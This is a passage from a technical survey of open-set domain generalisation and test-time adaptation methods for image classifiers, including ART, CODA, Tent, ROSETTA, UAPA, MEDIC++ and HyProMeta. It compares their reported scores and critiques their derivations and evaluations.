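| Office-Home | 58.8 / 69.8 | 64.3 / 65.3 | +1.1 |
| Office-31 | 70.7 / 65.9 | 82.1 / 75.2 | +10.3 |
| Digits | 29.7 / 65.7 | 34.3 / 63.8 | +3.7 |

TUR improves both accuracies only on Office-31, where all domains are photographs. That dataset accounts for more than half of the total gain. On the other three datasets, one accuracy rises and the other falls, so TUR may only have moved along an existing trade-off between the two.

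Random rejection again provides a baseline. On PACS, if the training half rejected enough additional inputs at random to match TUR's unknown accuracy, its known accuracy would be 32.9 per cent. TUR's 43.7 per cent is therefore a real improvement. On Digits, the version with TUR has lower unknown accuracy than the training half. If it rejected additional inputs at random to close that gap, its known accuracy would be 32.5 per cent, still higher than the training half's 29.7 per cent. The evidence for TUR is weakest on Office-Home, where the same procedure would leave the version with TUR at 56.0 per cent, below the training half's 58.8 per cent.

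Chen and colleagues also combined ART's training half with six existing adaptation methods. The best of them, AaD, raised the average H-score from 55.2 to 57.3, less than half TUR's gain. T3A reached 56.4. Like TUR, it leaves the weights fixed and compares images with stored examples.

### CODA

CODA differs from ART in both the training and the test-time step. Its classifier has several outputs for unknown classes, called virtual classes, while ART's has one. Chen and colleagues argue that different unknown classes should not have to share a region of the embedding space. Several outputs make this possible because they can cover separate areas, whereas ART's single output covers one convex area.

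For each source image, CODA adds ART's activation loss to ordinary cross-entropy and applies it to whichever virtual class currently has the highest logit. It also creates pseudo-unknowns by mixing the embeddings of two images from different classes:

mixture = μ × z₁ + (1 − μ) × z₂.

The mixture's label is the virtual class with the highest logit. Cross-entropy raises that logit further, and another loss term trains the model to rank the most similar known class second. The model therefore learns to rank a virtual class second for real images and a known class second for mixtures.

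Suppose a dog image has logits of 6 for dog, 0 for giraffe and 3 for the highest-scoring virtual class, while a giraffe image has logits of 0, 6 and 3. Because the last layer is linear, an equal mixture of their embeddings has a logit of 3 for all three classes. Activation on the real images has therefore produced only a tie halfway between the two clusters. Training on the mixture breaks the tie in favour of the virtual class, creating a region for unknowns between this pair. However, the loss does not assign mixtures of different pairs to different virtual classes, so one virtual class could end up with the mixtures from every pair.

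An ablation without any test-time step shows what each part adds. The averages below come from the H-scores on the four datasets.

| Training loss | Average H-score |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32.3 |
| With ART's activation loss | 50.6 |
| CODA's loss on real images | 55.1 |
| CODA's loss on mixtures | 52.9 |
| Both CODA losses | 57.6 |

CODA's loss on real images differs from ART's activation loss only in the number of outputs for unknown classes. Having several virtual classes therefore raises the score by about 4.5 points on average, although it lowers the score on Digits by 0.7 points. The two CODA losses together also outperform ART's complete training half, which averages 55.2.

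At test time, CODA keeps a memory bank of the embeddings and logits of earlier target images, along with a prototype for each known and virtual class. For a new image, it looks up similar embeddings in the bank and assigns each one to a prototype. If seven of ten similar embeddings are assigned to the dog prototype and three to a virtual class, the estimate for the image is 70 per cent dog and 30 per cent unknown. CODA blends such estimates into its stored class information and trains the network so that its predictions match the estimates.

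Two safeguards limit the damage from wrong estimates. The first weights each image in this training by exp(θ − H), where H is the entropy of its prediction and θ is a threshold, and leaves out images with an entropy of θ or more. With θ = 1, an entropy of 0.2 gives a weight of 2.2 and an entropy of 0.9 gives 1.1. The second is a loss that penalises predictions for moving away from those of a frozen copy of the source-trained model, so that the network does not forget what it learned. The entropy weight only protects against uncertain mistakes, because a horse that the network confidently labels "dog" gets one of the largest weights.

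The published formulas for this stage cannot be quite right as written. They select the least similar embeddings as neighbours and assign each embedding its highest probability for the prototype it least resembles. Both steps would work if the symbol defined as cosine similarity stood for a distance.

| Dataset | Known accuracy | Unknown accuracy | H-score | ART's H-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 54.3 | 63.8 | 58.3 | 52.3 |
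| Office-Home | 59.7 | 74.6 | 66.3 | 64.8 |
| Office-31 | 87.5 | 75.4 | 81.0 | 78.5 |
| Digits | 31.5 | 60.1 | 41.3 | 44.6 |

CODA averages 61.7, and its test-time stage contributes about 4 points of that. It beats ART on three datasets and loses to it on Digits, but Chen and colleagues leave ART out of CODA's results table. The comparison is also uncertain by several points, since TTT, an earlier adaptation method, scores 44.6 on Digits in ART's table and 40.6 in CODA's.

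It is unclear whether CODA processes each test image only once. Chen and colleagues classify it as a one-pass method, but they also plot its accuracy on PACS over 120 epochs of testing, which means 120 passes over the same images. A system in a car or clinic could not make 120 passes over its future inputs, so scores from repeated passes would overstate CODA's performance on a live stream.

The same group later presented another two-stage framework in *Activate and Adapt* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They report improvements on three benchmarks, both for live streams and for target data that the model can revisit.

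### Why entropy minimisation harms rejection

Tent damages ART's training half. The average H-score falls from 55.2 to 45.3, and on Office-Home it falls from 63.7 to 45.3.

Tent adjusts a network's normalisation layers to reduce the entropy of its predictions, H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ. For a single image, the gradient of the entropy on logit j is −pⱼ(log pⱼ + H). If the logits could move freely, a step would raise every logit whose probability is above exp(−H) and lower the rest. Suppose a painted horse has logits of 2 for dog, 1.5 for unknown and 0 for both giraffe and guitar. The probabilities are 53, 32, 7 and 7 per cent, and exp(−H) is 34 per cent. The step would raise the logit for "dog" and lower the one for "unknown", even though "unknown" is the second most likely class.

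If "unknown" had been ahead, the same step would have strengthened it. Raising confidence in this way also works against ART's smoothing.

*Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives another explanation. A logit is the product of the length of the class's weight vector, the length of the embedding and the cosine of the angle between them. Tent does not change the last layer's weights, so it can increase confidence most easily by making the embeddings longer. When Zhao and colleagues applied entropy minimisation to a stream of corrupted photographs and house numbers, the embeddings of all inputs grew longer, including those of unknown classes.

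Longer embeddings raise the highest class probability of unknown objects above a fixed threshold. Suppose a horse, which belongs to an unknown class, has logits of 1.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. Its highest probability is 55 per cent, so a threshold of 70 per cent rejects it. Doubling the length of the embedding doubles the logits and raises the highest probability to 81 per cent, so the system accepts the horse.

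This cannot be the whole explanation, because Tent also lowers AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. If all embeddings grew by the same factor, the order of the inputs by highest logit would stay the same, so AUROC would not change and a higher threshold would restore the old performance. The table gives results from Zhao and colleagues on CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with heavy artificial corruptions such as snow and blur. The unknown inputs are images of house numbers with the same corruptions.

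| Method | Closed-set accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 | OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.7 | 77.9 | 79.5 | 68.4 |
| Updated normalisation statistics only | 84.2 | 80.4 | 76.8 | 72.1 |
| Tent | 79.4 | 65.4 | 95.9 | 56.7 |
| Tent with UniEnt | 84.3 | 92.3 | 36.7 | 80.3 |
| Tent with ROSETTA | 84.3 | 93.8 | 29.9 | 81.4 |

In the second row, recomputing the means and variances of the normalisation layers on target data improves all four measures, so adaptation itself is not the problem. Tent also recomputes these statistics, so the damage in the third row comes from minimising entropy on a stream that includes unknown objects. This worsens both the recognition of known objects and the rejection of unknown ones.

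The papers disagree on whether Tent accepts too many inputs or rejects too many. *CODA* states that Tent tends to treat all inputs as known. A system that treated every input as known would have an unknown accuracy of zero, but in *CODA*'s own results for Tent on an ordinary network, unknown accuracy is higher than known accuracy on all four datasets, averaging 53.8 per cent compared with 35.5 per cent.

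### Separating the inputs before adapting

One remedy is to minimise entropy only on inputs that seem to belong to known classes. UniEnt (Gao, Zhang and Liu, 2024) splits each batch into two groups by fitting a mixture of two bell curves to a score such as energy. It then minimises entropy for the apparently known inputs and maximises it for the apparently unknown ones. This raises Tent's AUROC on CIFAR-10-C from 65.4 to 92.3 (see table). A variant, UniEnt+, uses weights to reduce the effect of inputs placed in the wrong group.

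Inputs often end up in the wrong group. Zhao and colleagues tested how well several scores separate known from unknown inputs. Even with the threshold that worked best on the test data, entropy sorted only 76 per cent of inputs correctly on CIFAR-10-C and 67 per cent on ImageNet-C. A method that relies on such a split makes the network more confident about some unknown objects and less confident about some known ones.

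Their own method, ROSETTA, keeps entropy minimisation for apparently known inputs, drops entropy maximisation, and adds two losses. The angular loss turns the embedding of an apparently known input towards the prototype of its predicted class, which makes the network more confident without lengthening the embedding. The norm loss shortens the embeddings of apparently unknown inputs, which lowers their logits.

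| Version, on CIFAR-10-C | Closed-set accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 79.4 | 65.4 | 95.9 |
| Entropy minimisation on apparently known inputs | 85.0 | 81.8 | 68.9 |
| With the angular loss | 85.7 | 85.6 | 65.7 |
| With the norm loss as well | 84.3 | 93.8 | 29.9 |

Restricting entropy minimisation to inputs that appear to belong to known classes undoes much of the damage. This version also includes a term that keeps the predictions in a batch from collapsing onto a few classes, so the improvement may not come entirely from selection. Adding the norm loss then more than halves the share of unknown inputs that are accepted, but lowers accuracy by 1.3 points. Zhao and colleagues present ROSETTA as separating the two goals, but some of the trade-off remains.

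These improvements depend on how easy the unknown objects are to distinguish from the known ones. House numbers look very different from the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-C, where the unknown images are corrupted versions of a set chosen to fool classifiers, Tent with ROSETTA has an AUROC of 57.4. At the threshold that accepts 95 per cent of known inputs, it accepts 95.1 per cent of unknown ones and UniEnt accepts 95.2 per cent, about as many as random scores would.

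Corruptions are also milder than a change from photographs to drawings. An experiment with video and sound comes closer to the problem of unseen domains. The networks learned seven actions, such as walking and jumping, from clips of humans or cartoon characters, and then had to recognise them in clips of another group. The unknown clips came from a collection of kitchen recordings. AEO, a 2025 method for combined video and sound, widens the entropy gap between apparently known and apparently unknown clips. The table gives H-scores.

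| Method | Human to animal | Human to cartoon | Cartoon to animal | Cartoon to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 25.1 | 2.8 | 52.1 | 45.2 |
| Tent | 37.8 | 14.1 | 36.4 | 38.4 |
| UniEnt | 38.6 | 3.6 | 60.7 | 53.3 |
| AEO | 53.3 | 31.1 | 55.6 | 57.3 |
| AEO with ROSETTA | 56.1 | 33.2 | 58.9 | 64.9 |

Tent improves both networks trained on humans, which rejected unknown inputs worse than chance before adaptation (AUROCs of 45.9 and 22.5, where chance is 50). It harms both networks trained on cartoons, which already rejected unknown inputs better than chance (70.8 and 67.7).

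UniEnt also does poorly when the domain changes from humans to cartoons, where its H-score of 3.6 is barely better than no adaptation. The AUROC is 22.5, which means that unknown clips usually get higher familiarity scores than known ones. Splitting the clips by these scores puts many in the wrong group, and UniEnt then trains the network in the wrong direction on them. Nobody can check for this in deployment, because measuring AUROC requires labels.

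*Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (Hu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) presents UAPA, a method meant to improve the split between known and unknown inputs by combining two scores. One compares the input's embedding with the class weights of a frozen copy of the source model, which adaptation cannot corrupt. The other measures uncertainty from the current model's logits. UAPA then minimises entropy for apparently known inputs, maximises it for apparently unknown ones, and moves the embeddings towards or away from class prototypes that it updates as test inputs arrive.

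On CIFAR-10-C, UAPA accepts 13.6 per cent of unknown inputs at the 95 per cent threshold, compared with 37.3 per cent for UniEnt. Its OSCR averaged over CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C is 70.2, about 2 points above UniEnt, the strongest earlier method. On Tiny-ImageNet-C, which has 200 classes, UAPA accepts 81 per cent of unknown inputs with a ResNet-50 and 95 per cent with a vision transformer, the latter no better than chance.

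A lead of 2 points is small compared with the differences between studies' scores for the same method. Hu and colleagues obtain an OSCR of 76.3 for ROSETTA on CIFAR-10-C, whereas Zhao and colleagues report 81.4. For EATA, an older method that adapts only to low-entropy inputs, the two studies report 46.7 and 72.6. Their scores for the network before adaptation are the same, so the differences must come from how each group ran the methods. With ROSETTA's original score, UAPA would lead by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10-C.

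### Dependence on the input stream

All these methods let earlier inputs influence later answers, which makes them harder to certify. An assessor can test a fixed model on a random sample and treat each image as an independent trial. If the model accepts none of 300 unknown images, the assessor can be 95 per cent confident that it accepts fewer than 1 per cent of such images. With TUR, the 300 trials are not independent, because wrongly accepting one horse changes the prototype that helps decide whether to accept the next. The assessor would have to repeat the test on many streams and specify which streams the result covers.

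Chen and colleagues tested ART with the target images in four different orders. The average H-score ranged only from 60.0 to 60.3, and the largest difference on any dataset was 0.7 points. They conclude that TUR is insensitive to order, but they do not explain how they chose the orders. If they shuffled the images at random, known and unknown objects were well mixed in every stream, whereas a real camera may record only known objects for hours, or the same new object for minutes.

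Such streams could distort TUR's target prototypes because of how it updates them. Each new embedding has a weight of 0.3, so the two most recent images make up 51 per cent of a target prototype, and after ten updates less than 3 per cent of the original remains. If the system accepted ten horses in a row as dogs, they would almost completely replace the target prototype for dogs. The damage is limited because the source prototypes and stored source embeddings stay fixed, so a dog prototype built from horses would mostly cause more disagreements and send more images to the memory bank.

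The memory bank has the opposite weakness. Its entries grow with the stream, so old mistakes never disappear. If no unknown objects arrive for a long time, the "unknown" entry gains only embeddings of known objects that the classifier misjudged. The average for "unknown" then drifts towards these objects, and the system may reject more of them.

The results of methods that work on batches depend on what each batch contains. UAPA rescales its uncertainty score so that the least certain input in a batch gets about 1 and the most certain gets 0. A painted dog with a raw score of 0.3 gets about 0.5 in a batch that ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, but about 1 in a batch that ranges from 0.1 to 0.3. In a batch without unknown objects, a known object still gets a score of about 1. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. Their proof that one threshold can separate known from unknown inputs across the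 whole stream requires every known input in every batch to score lower than every unknown input in any batch.

ROSETTA and UAPA also contain a term that rewards varied predictions across a batch. This prevents the network from giving every input the same label, but it also pushes the network away from the correct answer when all the inputs belong to one class, such as when a camera records only dogs for a while.

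The objection is weaker for TUR, which does not change the model's weights. An operator can save its prototypes and memory bank, reproduce any decision, and reset the system when something goes wrong. An operator can also let a system adapt for a limited time, freeze it and test the frozen version, although this requires labelled target images. A fixed model is easier to test, but testing it on cartoons does not certify it for paintings either.

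Adaptation offers a modest gain in return, about 5 points of H-score for ART and 4 for CODA. A stricter design could rule out the worst outcome by assigning a known class only when the fixed model and the adapted system agree on it. The combined system would then never accept an unknown object that the fixed model rejects, whatever the stream contained. For ART on Office-Home, it would reject at least 69.8 per cent of unknown objects, compared with 65.3 per cent for TUR alone. But its accuracy on known objects could not exceed 58.8 per cent, so it would lose the whole 5.5-point gain from adaptation.

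## One-vs-all classifiers and meta-learning

With several source domains, developers can simulate a change of style during training. They train the network on some of the styles, check it on another, and keep the weights fixed after deployment. *Generalizable Decision Boundaries* introduced MEDIC, a method that combines this simulation with a separate yes-or-no decision for each known class.

### One yes-or-no decision per class

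A one-vs-all classifier predicts whether an image belongs to one particular class, such as dog. A model with four known classes has four of these classifiers, each with a "yes" and a "no" output whose probabilities add up to one. Unlike softmax probabilities, the four "yes" probabilities need not add up to one. For a painted horse, they might be 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

Wang and colleagues take this part of MEDIC from OVANet. An ordinary softmax classifier first picks the most likely known class. The one-vs-all classifier for that class then gives a confidence score, and the model labels the input "unknown" if the score is below a threshold.

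Write pₖ for the "yes" probability of the classifier for class k, t for the true class, and h for the wrong class with the highest "yes" probability. The loss for one image is

one-vs-all loss = −log pₜ − log(1 − pₕ).

Suppose a cartoon dog gets "yes" probabilities of 0.9 for dog, 0.4 for giraffe, 0.2 for elephant and 0.1 for guitar. The image is a positive example for the dog classifier and a negative one for the giraffe classifier, which has the highest probability among the wrong classes. The loss is 0.11 for dog plus 0.51 for giraffe, or 0.62. A training step raises the dog probability and lowers the giraffe probability, while the elephant and guitar outputs do not enter the loss. MEDIC adds this loss to ordinary cross-entropy.

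### Boundaries that fit too tightly

With six equally common known classes, updating every classifier on every image would give the dog classifier five negative examples for each positive one. The hardest-negative rule removes this imbalance on average, because each image supplies exactly one positive and one negative update. The negatives are still more varied than the positives, because they come from five other classes while the positives are all dogs.

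Wang and colleagues argue that training then concentrates on the negatives, which are easier to fit, leaving the boundary close to the dogs in the source domains. A dog in a new style can fall outside that boundary, so the model rejects a known object. In their 2026 extension of the work, with sketches as the target, the one-vs-all classifiers had an average confidence of 75.6 per cent on positive samples and 84.3 per cent on negative ones after ordinary training.

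Their remedy is meta-learning. Each round of training makes a trial update on one task, measures how well the updated network does on a second, and then changes the original weights to improve performance on both.

### DAML: mixing across domains

Shu and colleagues had already used meta-learning in DAML (domain-augmented meta-learning), their original method for open domain generalisation. In this setting, the source domains can have different classes, so a network trained only on cartoons may get no images of horses. DAML trains one network per source domain and compensates for the missing classes in three ways, described here for the cartoon network.

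1. It averages the embeddings of one image from each domain with random weights, and averages their labels with the same weights. Weights of 0.7 for a cartoon guitar, 0.2 for a photographed horse and 0.1 for a sketched house produce an example that is 70 per cent guitar, 20 per cent horse and 10 per cent house. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates positive numbers that add up to one.
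2. The networks of the other domains predict labels for the cartoon images, and the cartoon network learns to match a random average of these predictions.
3. The cartoon network makes a trial update on its own images, these predicted labels and mixtures weighted towards cartoons. The procedure then tests the updated network on images from the other domains and on mixtures weighted towards those domains. The final update lowers the sum of the two losses.

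At test time, DAML averages the probabilities from all the networks and rejects the image if the highest average falls below a threshold. Wang and colleagues regard DAML as mainly a method for domain shift because no training example represents an unknown class.

DAML raised the average H-score on PACS from 44.8 to 51.9 and the accuracy on known classes from 55.2 to 65.5 per cent, compared with ordinary training on the pooled images. In a harder experiment with three unrelated datasets as sources (Office-31, STL-10 and VisDA2017) and DomainNet images as targets, the H-score rose from 46.3 to 51.7.

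Most of the benefit seems to come from the additional training examples. On Office-Home, the complete method reached 56.5 per cent accuracy, and removing meta-learning lowered this to 55.3 per cent. Meta-learning without mixtures or predicted labels reached only 53.6 per cent.

### A single network that stays close to its pretraining

Running one network per source domain, as DAML does, is slow and takes a lot of computation. With three source domains, Chung and colleagues measured 10.9 billion operations and 8.4 milliseconds per image for DAML, compared with 3.6 billion and 3.3 milliseconds for their own single-network method, RPF.

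RPF relies on features learned from ImageNet. It first trains only the last layer, because a newly initialised last layer would otherwise cause large early changes to the feature extractor. It then trains the whole network with cross-entropy and two further terms. The feature term penalises the squared distance between an image's embedding and a class prototype derived from the original pretrained features. The head term rewards high entropy in the last layer's predictions on those pretrained features, which makes the network less confident.

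The table gives results on Office-Home with Shu's arrangement of classes.

| Version | Accuracy on known classes | H-score |
|---|---|---|
| DAML | 56.5 | 53.3 |
| Pretrained last layer only | 56.4 | 52.8 |
| With the feature term | 57.3 | 53.6 |
| With the head term | 57.1 | 52.8 |
| With both terms (RPF) | 58.7 | 54.5 |
| Both terms, no pretrained last layer | 53.8 | 50.7 |

Training the last layer first matters most, and doing this alone almost matches DAML. RPF's H-score is 1.2 points higher than DAML's, while both methods' results varied by about half a point between runs. Chung and colleagues focused on classifying known objects more accurately, relying on Vaze's finding that more accurate classifiers also reject unknown objects better. Their accuracy did rise more than their H-score.

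### MEDIC: four tasks on two diagonals

Earlier meta-learning methods such as MLDG rehearse a change of domain by training on some source domains and testing on others. MEDIC also divides the classes. In each round it splits both the source domains and the known classes into two random groups, which creates four tasks. With photographs and cartoons of four classes, they could be:

| | Dog, giraffe | Elephant, guitar |
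|---|---|---|
| Photographs | A | B |
| Cartoons | C | D |

MEDIC trains on one diagonal, A and D, and tests on the other, B and C. Let the same capital letters stand for the losses on these tasks and the small letters a, b, c and d for their gradients. If w is the network's current weights, the trial update is

w′ = w − α(a + d),

where α is the step size. The quantity to minimise is

A(w) + D(w) + β[B(w′) + C(w′)],

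where β sets the importance of the test tasks. For a small step, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

B(w′) ≈ B(w) − α(a + d)·b,

and the same holds for C. Substituting both turns the objective into

A + D + β(B + C) − αβ(a·b + a·c + d·b + d·c),

with all losses and gradients taken at w. The last bracket contains dot products of gradients. Because it has a minus sign, minimising the objective makes these products larger.

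Suppose a + d is (2, 0), b is (1, 1) and α is 0.1. The dot product is 2, so training on the first diagonal also lowers the loss on task B by about 0.2. If b were (−1, 1), the dot product would be −2 and the same update would raise that loss by about 0.2. The additional term steers training towards weights where the dot product is positive.

With the diagonal arrangement, the gradient products a·b and d·c compare different classes within one domain, while a·c and d·b compare the same classes across two domains. MLDG would train on A and B and test on C and D, so it would never compare different classes within a domain. For the dog classifier, tasks A and C contain dogs, while B and D contain only negatives. If learning to reject a photographed elephant also lowers the classifier's score for photographed dogs, the gradients of A and B conflict, and training with MEDIC favours weights that reduce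 this conflict.

One weakness in the derivation is its use of a dot product. Wang and colleagues describe the aim as a small angle between gradients, but a dot product also increases when the gradients get longer, so the term can increase even if they are no better aligned.

The other problem is that the published algorithm does not follow the objective's exact gradient. It uses the gradients of B and C at w′ but ignores how w′ depends on w, which drops half of the derivative of each dot product. Because the order of the diagonals is random, the update still includes the reward on average, but at half strength. Wang and colleagues say their 2026 proof does not need this averaging, but the proof applies to the objective, and the new algorithm's update still needs it.

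### MEDIC++: how many steps?

MEDIC++, published in June 2026, allows more tasks and more steps per round. The standard version splits the source domains and the classes into three groups each, giving nine tasks. It assigns these tasks at random to successive updates, then moves the original weights part of the way towards the weights reached after the last update.

The method matches two tasks, meaning that it rewards agreement between their gradients, only if they are in different steps. Nine tasks form 36 pairs. If they are divided into three steps of three tasks, each step contains three unmatched pairs, so 27 pairs are matched. For t tasks divided evenly over n steps, the number of matches is ½t²(1 − 1/n), so a few steps are enough to get most of the possible matches.

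Wang and colleagues varied the number of steps on PACS with a ResNet-50 backbone.

| Steps | Matched pairs (of 36) | Closed-set accuracy | OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 88.60 | 81.66 |
| 2 | 20 | 90.31 | 84.46 |
| 3 | 27 | 91.10 | 85.20 |
| 4 | 30 | 90.28 | 84.49 |
| 5 | 32 | 90.23 | 84.46 |
| 7 | 34 | 88.92 | 81.45 |
| 9 | 36 | 86.56 | 77.27 |

Nine steps match every pair and produce the worst result. The likely reason is batch normalisation, which rescales features using the mean and variance of the current batch. A step with a single task contains only two of the six known classes. Rescaling each such batch separately makes the statistics of different classes similar, which removes information that separates them. With three tasks per step, a batch usually contains more classes.

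MEDIC++ can also group classes based on how often the network confuses them. It picks a class at random, draws the next one according to how often the network mistakes the first for it, and places the two in different tasks. This raised OSCR from 84.7 to 85.2 and left accuracy unchanged. The method processes as many images per round as ordinary training, but it takes more steps and so uses the hardware less efficiently.

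### Results with one unknown class

The main PACS experiments use six known classes, with "person" as the only unknown one. The comparison includes ARPL, a method designed for open-set recognition. The last four columns give the OSCR for each target domain.

| Method | H-score | OSCR | Photo | Painting | Cartoon | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.18 | 79.97 | 96.7 | 82.4 | 70.6 | 70.2 |
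| ARPL | 77.88 | 78.74 | 96.9 | 80.3 | 68.3 | 69.5 |
| MEDIC | 83.03 | 84.85 | 95.8 | 85.8 | 78.3 | 79.5 |
| MEDIC++ | 83.55 | 85.20 | 97.0 | 85.8 | 78.4 | 79.6 |

The improvement comes almost entirely from drawn and painted targets. Ordinary training already does so well on photographs that little improvement is possible, and MEDIC does slightly worse on them. MEDIC++ scores only 0.35 OSCR points higher than MEDIC, and the published tables do not show how much the results vary between runs.

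ARPL has a lower OSCR than ordinary training, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that recognising known classes in the new domain is the more urgent problem. In their other results, however, ARPL beats ordinary training by 1.8 points with the smaller ResNet-18 and by 1.4 points with GFNet, a different type of network. A method designed only for rejection may therefore help in a new domain, but much less reliably than MEDIC.

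The methods in the table also differ in both training method and classifiers, since ordinary training there uses no one-vs-all classifiers. An ablation with the same backbone separates the effects of these two changes, measured by OSCR.

| Gradients matched across | Softmax classifier only | With one-vs-all classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0 | 81.0 |
| Domains (MLDG) | 80.0 | 82.5 |
| Classes | 80.3 | 82.9 |
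| Domains and classes (MEDIC) | 82.0 | 84.9 |

One-vs-all classifiers alone add 1.0 point and gradient matching alone adds 2.0, but together they add 4.9. Matching across classes is at least as useful as matching across domains, which supports dividing the classes.

Class-wise matching matters even more with a single source domain, because no other domain is available to simulate a domain shift during training. Wang and colleagues trained on one PACS domain and tested on the other three. The average OSCR was 50.2 with ordinary training, 54.0 with CrossMatch, which creates synthetic images, and 64.2 with MEDIC++.

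On DomainNet, with 100 known and 245 unknown classes, MEDIC++ raises OSCR only slightly, from 46.21 with ordinary training to 48.05. SWAD, which has no special treatment of unknown classes, already reaches 47.52. MEDIC++ also raises closed-set accuracy from 54.67 to 56.13 per cent, so the gap between closed-set accuracy and OSCR shrinks by only 0.4 points, from 8.5 to 8.1. Most of the improvement on DomainNet therefore comes from classifying known objects more accurately. On PACS the gap shrinks from 8.2 to 5.9 points, so the method does improve rejection there.

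### Does a balanced boundary explain the gain?

MEDIC almost removes the difference in confidence between positive and negative samples that Wang and colleagues found after ordinary training. With sketches as the target domain, its average confidence is 82.2 per cent on positive samples and 82.1 per cent on negative ones. For MEDIC++, the figures are 85.1 and 85.2 per cent.

Wang and colleagues also explain why balance should help. Suppose a classifier gives an average output of 0.1 for dogs and 0.9 for giraffes. If its output changes linearly between the two classes, it is 0.5 at the halfway point. The classifier is most uncertain there, and unknown objects may well lie there too. If the average for dogs were 0.3, the halfway value would be 0.6, and the classifier would favour "giraffe". They offer this as intuition, since deep networks are rarely linear.

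One of their ablations casts doubt on the explanation. Adding a term to ordinary training that pushed the positive and negative outputs towards equality lowered OSCR from 81.0 to 80.6, whereas sampling domains and classes equally raised it to 82.2. The balanced outputs may therefore be a side effect of whatever makes MEDIC work. Alternatively, the term may have been a poor way to achieve balance, but the published description gives little detail about it.

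### EBiL-HaDS: rehearsing on the hardest domain

MEDIC divides the source domains in a fixed order, regardless of how difficult each one is. *Advancing Open-Set Domain Generalization Using Evidential Bi-Level Hardest Domain Scheduler* (Peng, Wen and colleagues, 2024) replaces this order with a choice based on the network's progress. Its method, EBiL-HaDS, adds a second network, the follower, which learns to predict the main network's confidence on each image.

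In each round, the method reserves two known classes at random and uses the follower to find the domain where predicted confidence for them is lowest. It also considers how often it has chosen each domain before. If sketches are the hardest domain and the reserved classes are dog and giraffe, the training half contains dogs and giraffes from the other domains and sketches of the remaining classes. The test half contains sketches of dogs and giraffes and the remaining classes from the other domains. These halves are again MEDIC's two diagonals, with the hardest domain always on its own.

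The choice depends on reliable confidence scores, because a domain on which the main network is confidently wrong would look easy. To make the scores more reliable, Peng and colleagues use evidential learning, which treats the outputs as amounts of evidence for each class, and train two sets of outputs to base their predictions on different features.

With ResNet-50 on PACS, EBiL-HaDS has an H-score of 83.97 and an OSCR of 86.12, compared with 85.20 for MEDIC++. Its advantage over MEDIC is larger on Digits-DG, where OSCR rises from 71.2 to 75.9. Peng and colleagues also compare their scheduler on Digits-DG with a random order, which scores 71.2, but that comparison includes the benefit of the evidential loss. The scheduler without this loss reaches 72.4, and the loss with the old fixed order reaches 72.0, so neither part helps much alone.

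In the same experiments, MEDIC did worse when Peng and colleagues replaced ResNet-50 with the much larger ResNet-152. Its OSCR on PACS fell from 84.85 to 78.37 and its H-score from 83.03 to 69.52. Its closed-set accuracy fell by less than a point, so the larger network named known objects almost as well but separated them from people much less reliably. Peng and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Their own method, EBiL-HaDS, kept an OSCR of 86.25 with the larger network, but they chose the settings for both methods and may have tuned their own more carefully.

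### HyProMeta: wrong labels in the source data

All these methods assume that the training labels are correct. Peng, Wen and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of wrong labels in *Mitigating Label Noise using Prompt-Based Hyperbolic Meta-Learning in Open-Set Domain Generalization*. They replaced 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the known-class labels in PACS and Digits-DG with random wrong ones. In a further test, they replaced half of the labels, favouring replacements with similar meanings, so that a horse was more likely to be labelled a dog than a guitar.

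HyProMeta first tries to find the wrong labels. It places the embeddings in hyperbolic space, a curved space in which distances grow rapidly towards the edge, and computes a prototype for each class in each source domain. It keeps an image's label if the image is closer to the prototype of its labelled class than the most common distance for that class. Otherwise it gives the image the label of the nearest prototype. This rule will flag many correct labels, but the nearest prototype will often have the same label, leaving it unchanged.

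HyProMeta then makes a trial update on images from one domain, with both trusted and corrected labels, and tests the result on images with trusted labels from two domains. It also trains on pseudo-unknowns, which are synthetic images labelled "unknown". To make one, it averages two images of different classes and replaces a rectangle of the result with the matching rectangle from a "prompt", an image whose pixels the method adjusts during training.

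The table shows OSCR on PACS with ResNet-18. MEDIC appears twice, once with the softmax probability as its confidence and once with the one-vs-all score.

| Wrong labels | Best method apart from MEDIC and HyProMeta | MEDIC, softmax | MEDIC, one-vs-all | HyProMeta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, random | 42.97 | 41.96 | 42.76 | 48.20 |
| 50%, random | 39.19 | 38.02 | 34.62 | 43.98 |
| 80%, random | 16.59 | 14.78 | 11.17 | 25.09 |
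| 50%, similar classes | 30.47 | 23.54 | 23.93 | 37.80 |

HyProMeta beats the best alternative in every row by about 5 to 9 points, but absolute scores are low. MEDIC's OSCR on the same backbone is 77.89 with correct labels, so making 20 per cent of the labels wrong appears to lower it by 35 points. A drop this large suggests that other training settings may also have differed between the two experiments.

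The two MEDIC columns show a weakness of one-vs-all rejection. Its score beats the softmax probability with correct labels, but falls more than 3 points below it when half or more of Peng and colleagues' labels are randomly wrong. The hardest-negative rule plausibly explains this. If a picture of a dog is labelled "giraffe", the class other than "giraffe" with the highest "yes" probability will often be "dog". The loss then trains the dog classifier to reject a dog, and this happens more often the better that classifier already recognises dogs.

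## Synthetic unknown images and vision-language models

Some methods train the network on synthetic examples of unknown classes, called pseudo-unknowns, which one-vs-all classifiers and gradient matching do not provide. Rejection then becomes ordinary classification with one additional class. PROSER, CODA and HyProMeta make pseudo-unknowns by mixing known classes. Other methods alter the source images or generate new ones, and differ mainly in how closely their pseudo-unknowns are meant to resemble the known classes.

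### How close a pseudo-unknown should be

Suppose a network places images along a line. The cartoon dogs it trains on lie between 0 and 2. At test time, painted dogs will reach as far as 3, and wolves, an unknown class, will lie at 4. Suppose training puts the boundary halfway between the outermost cartoon dog and the pseudo-unknowns.

| Pseudo-unknowns at | Boundary | Painted dogs | Wolves |
|---|---|---|---|
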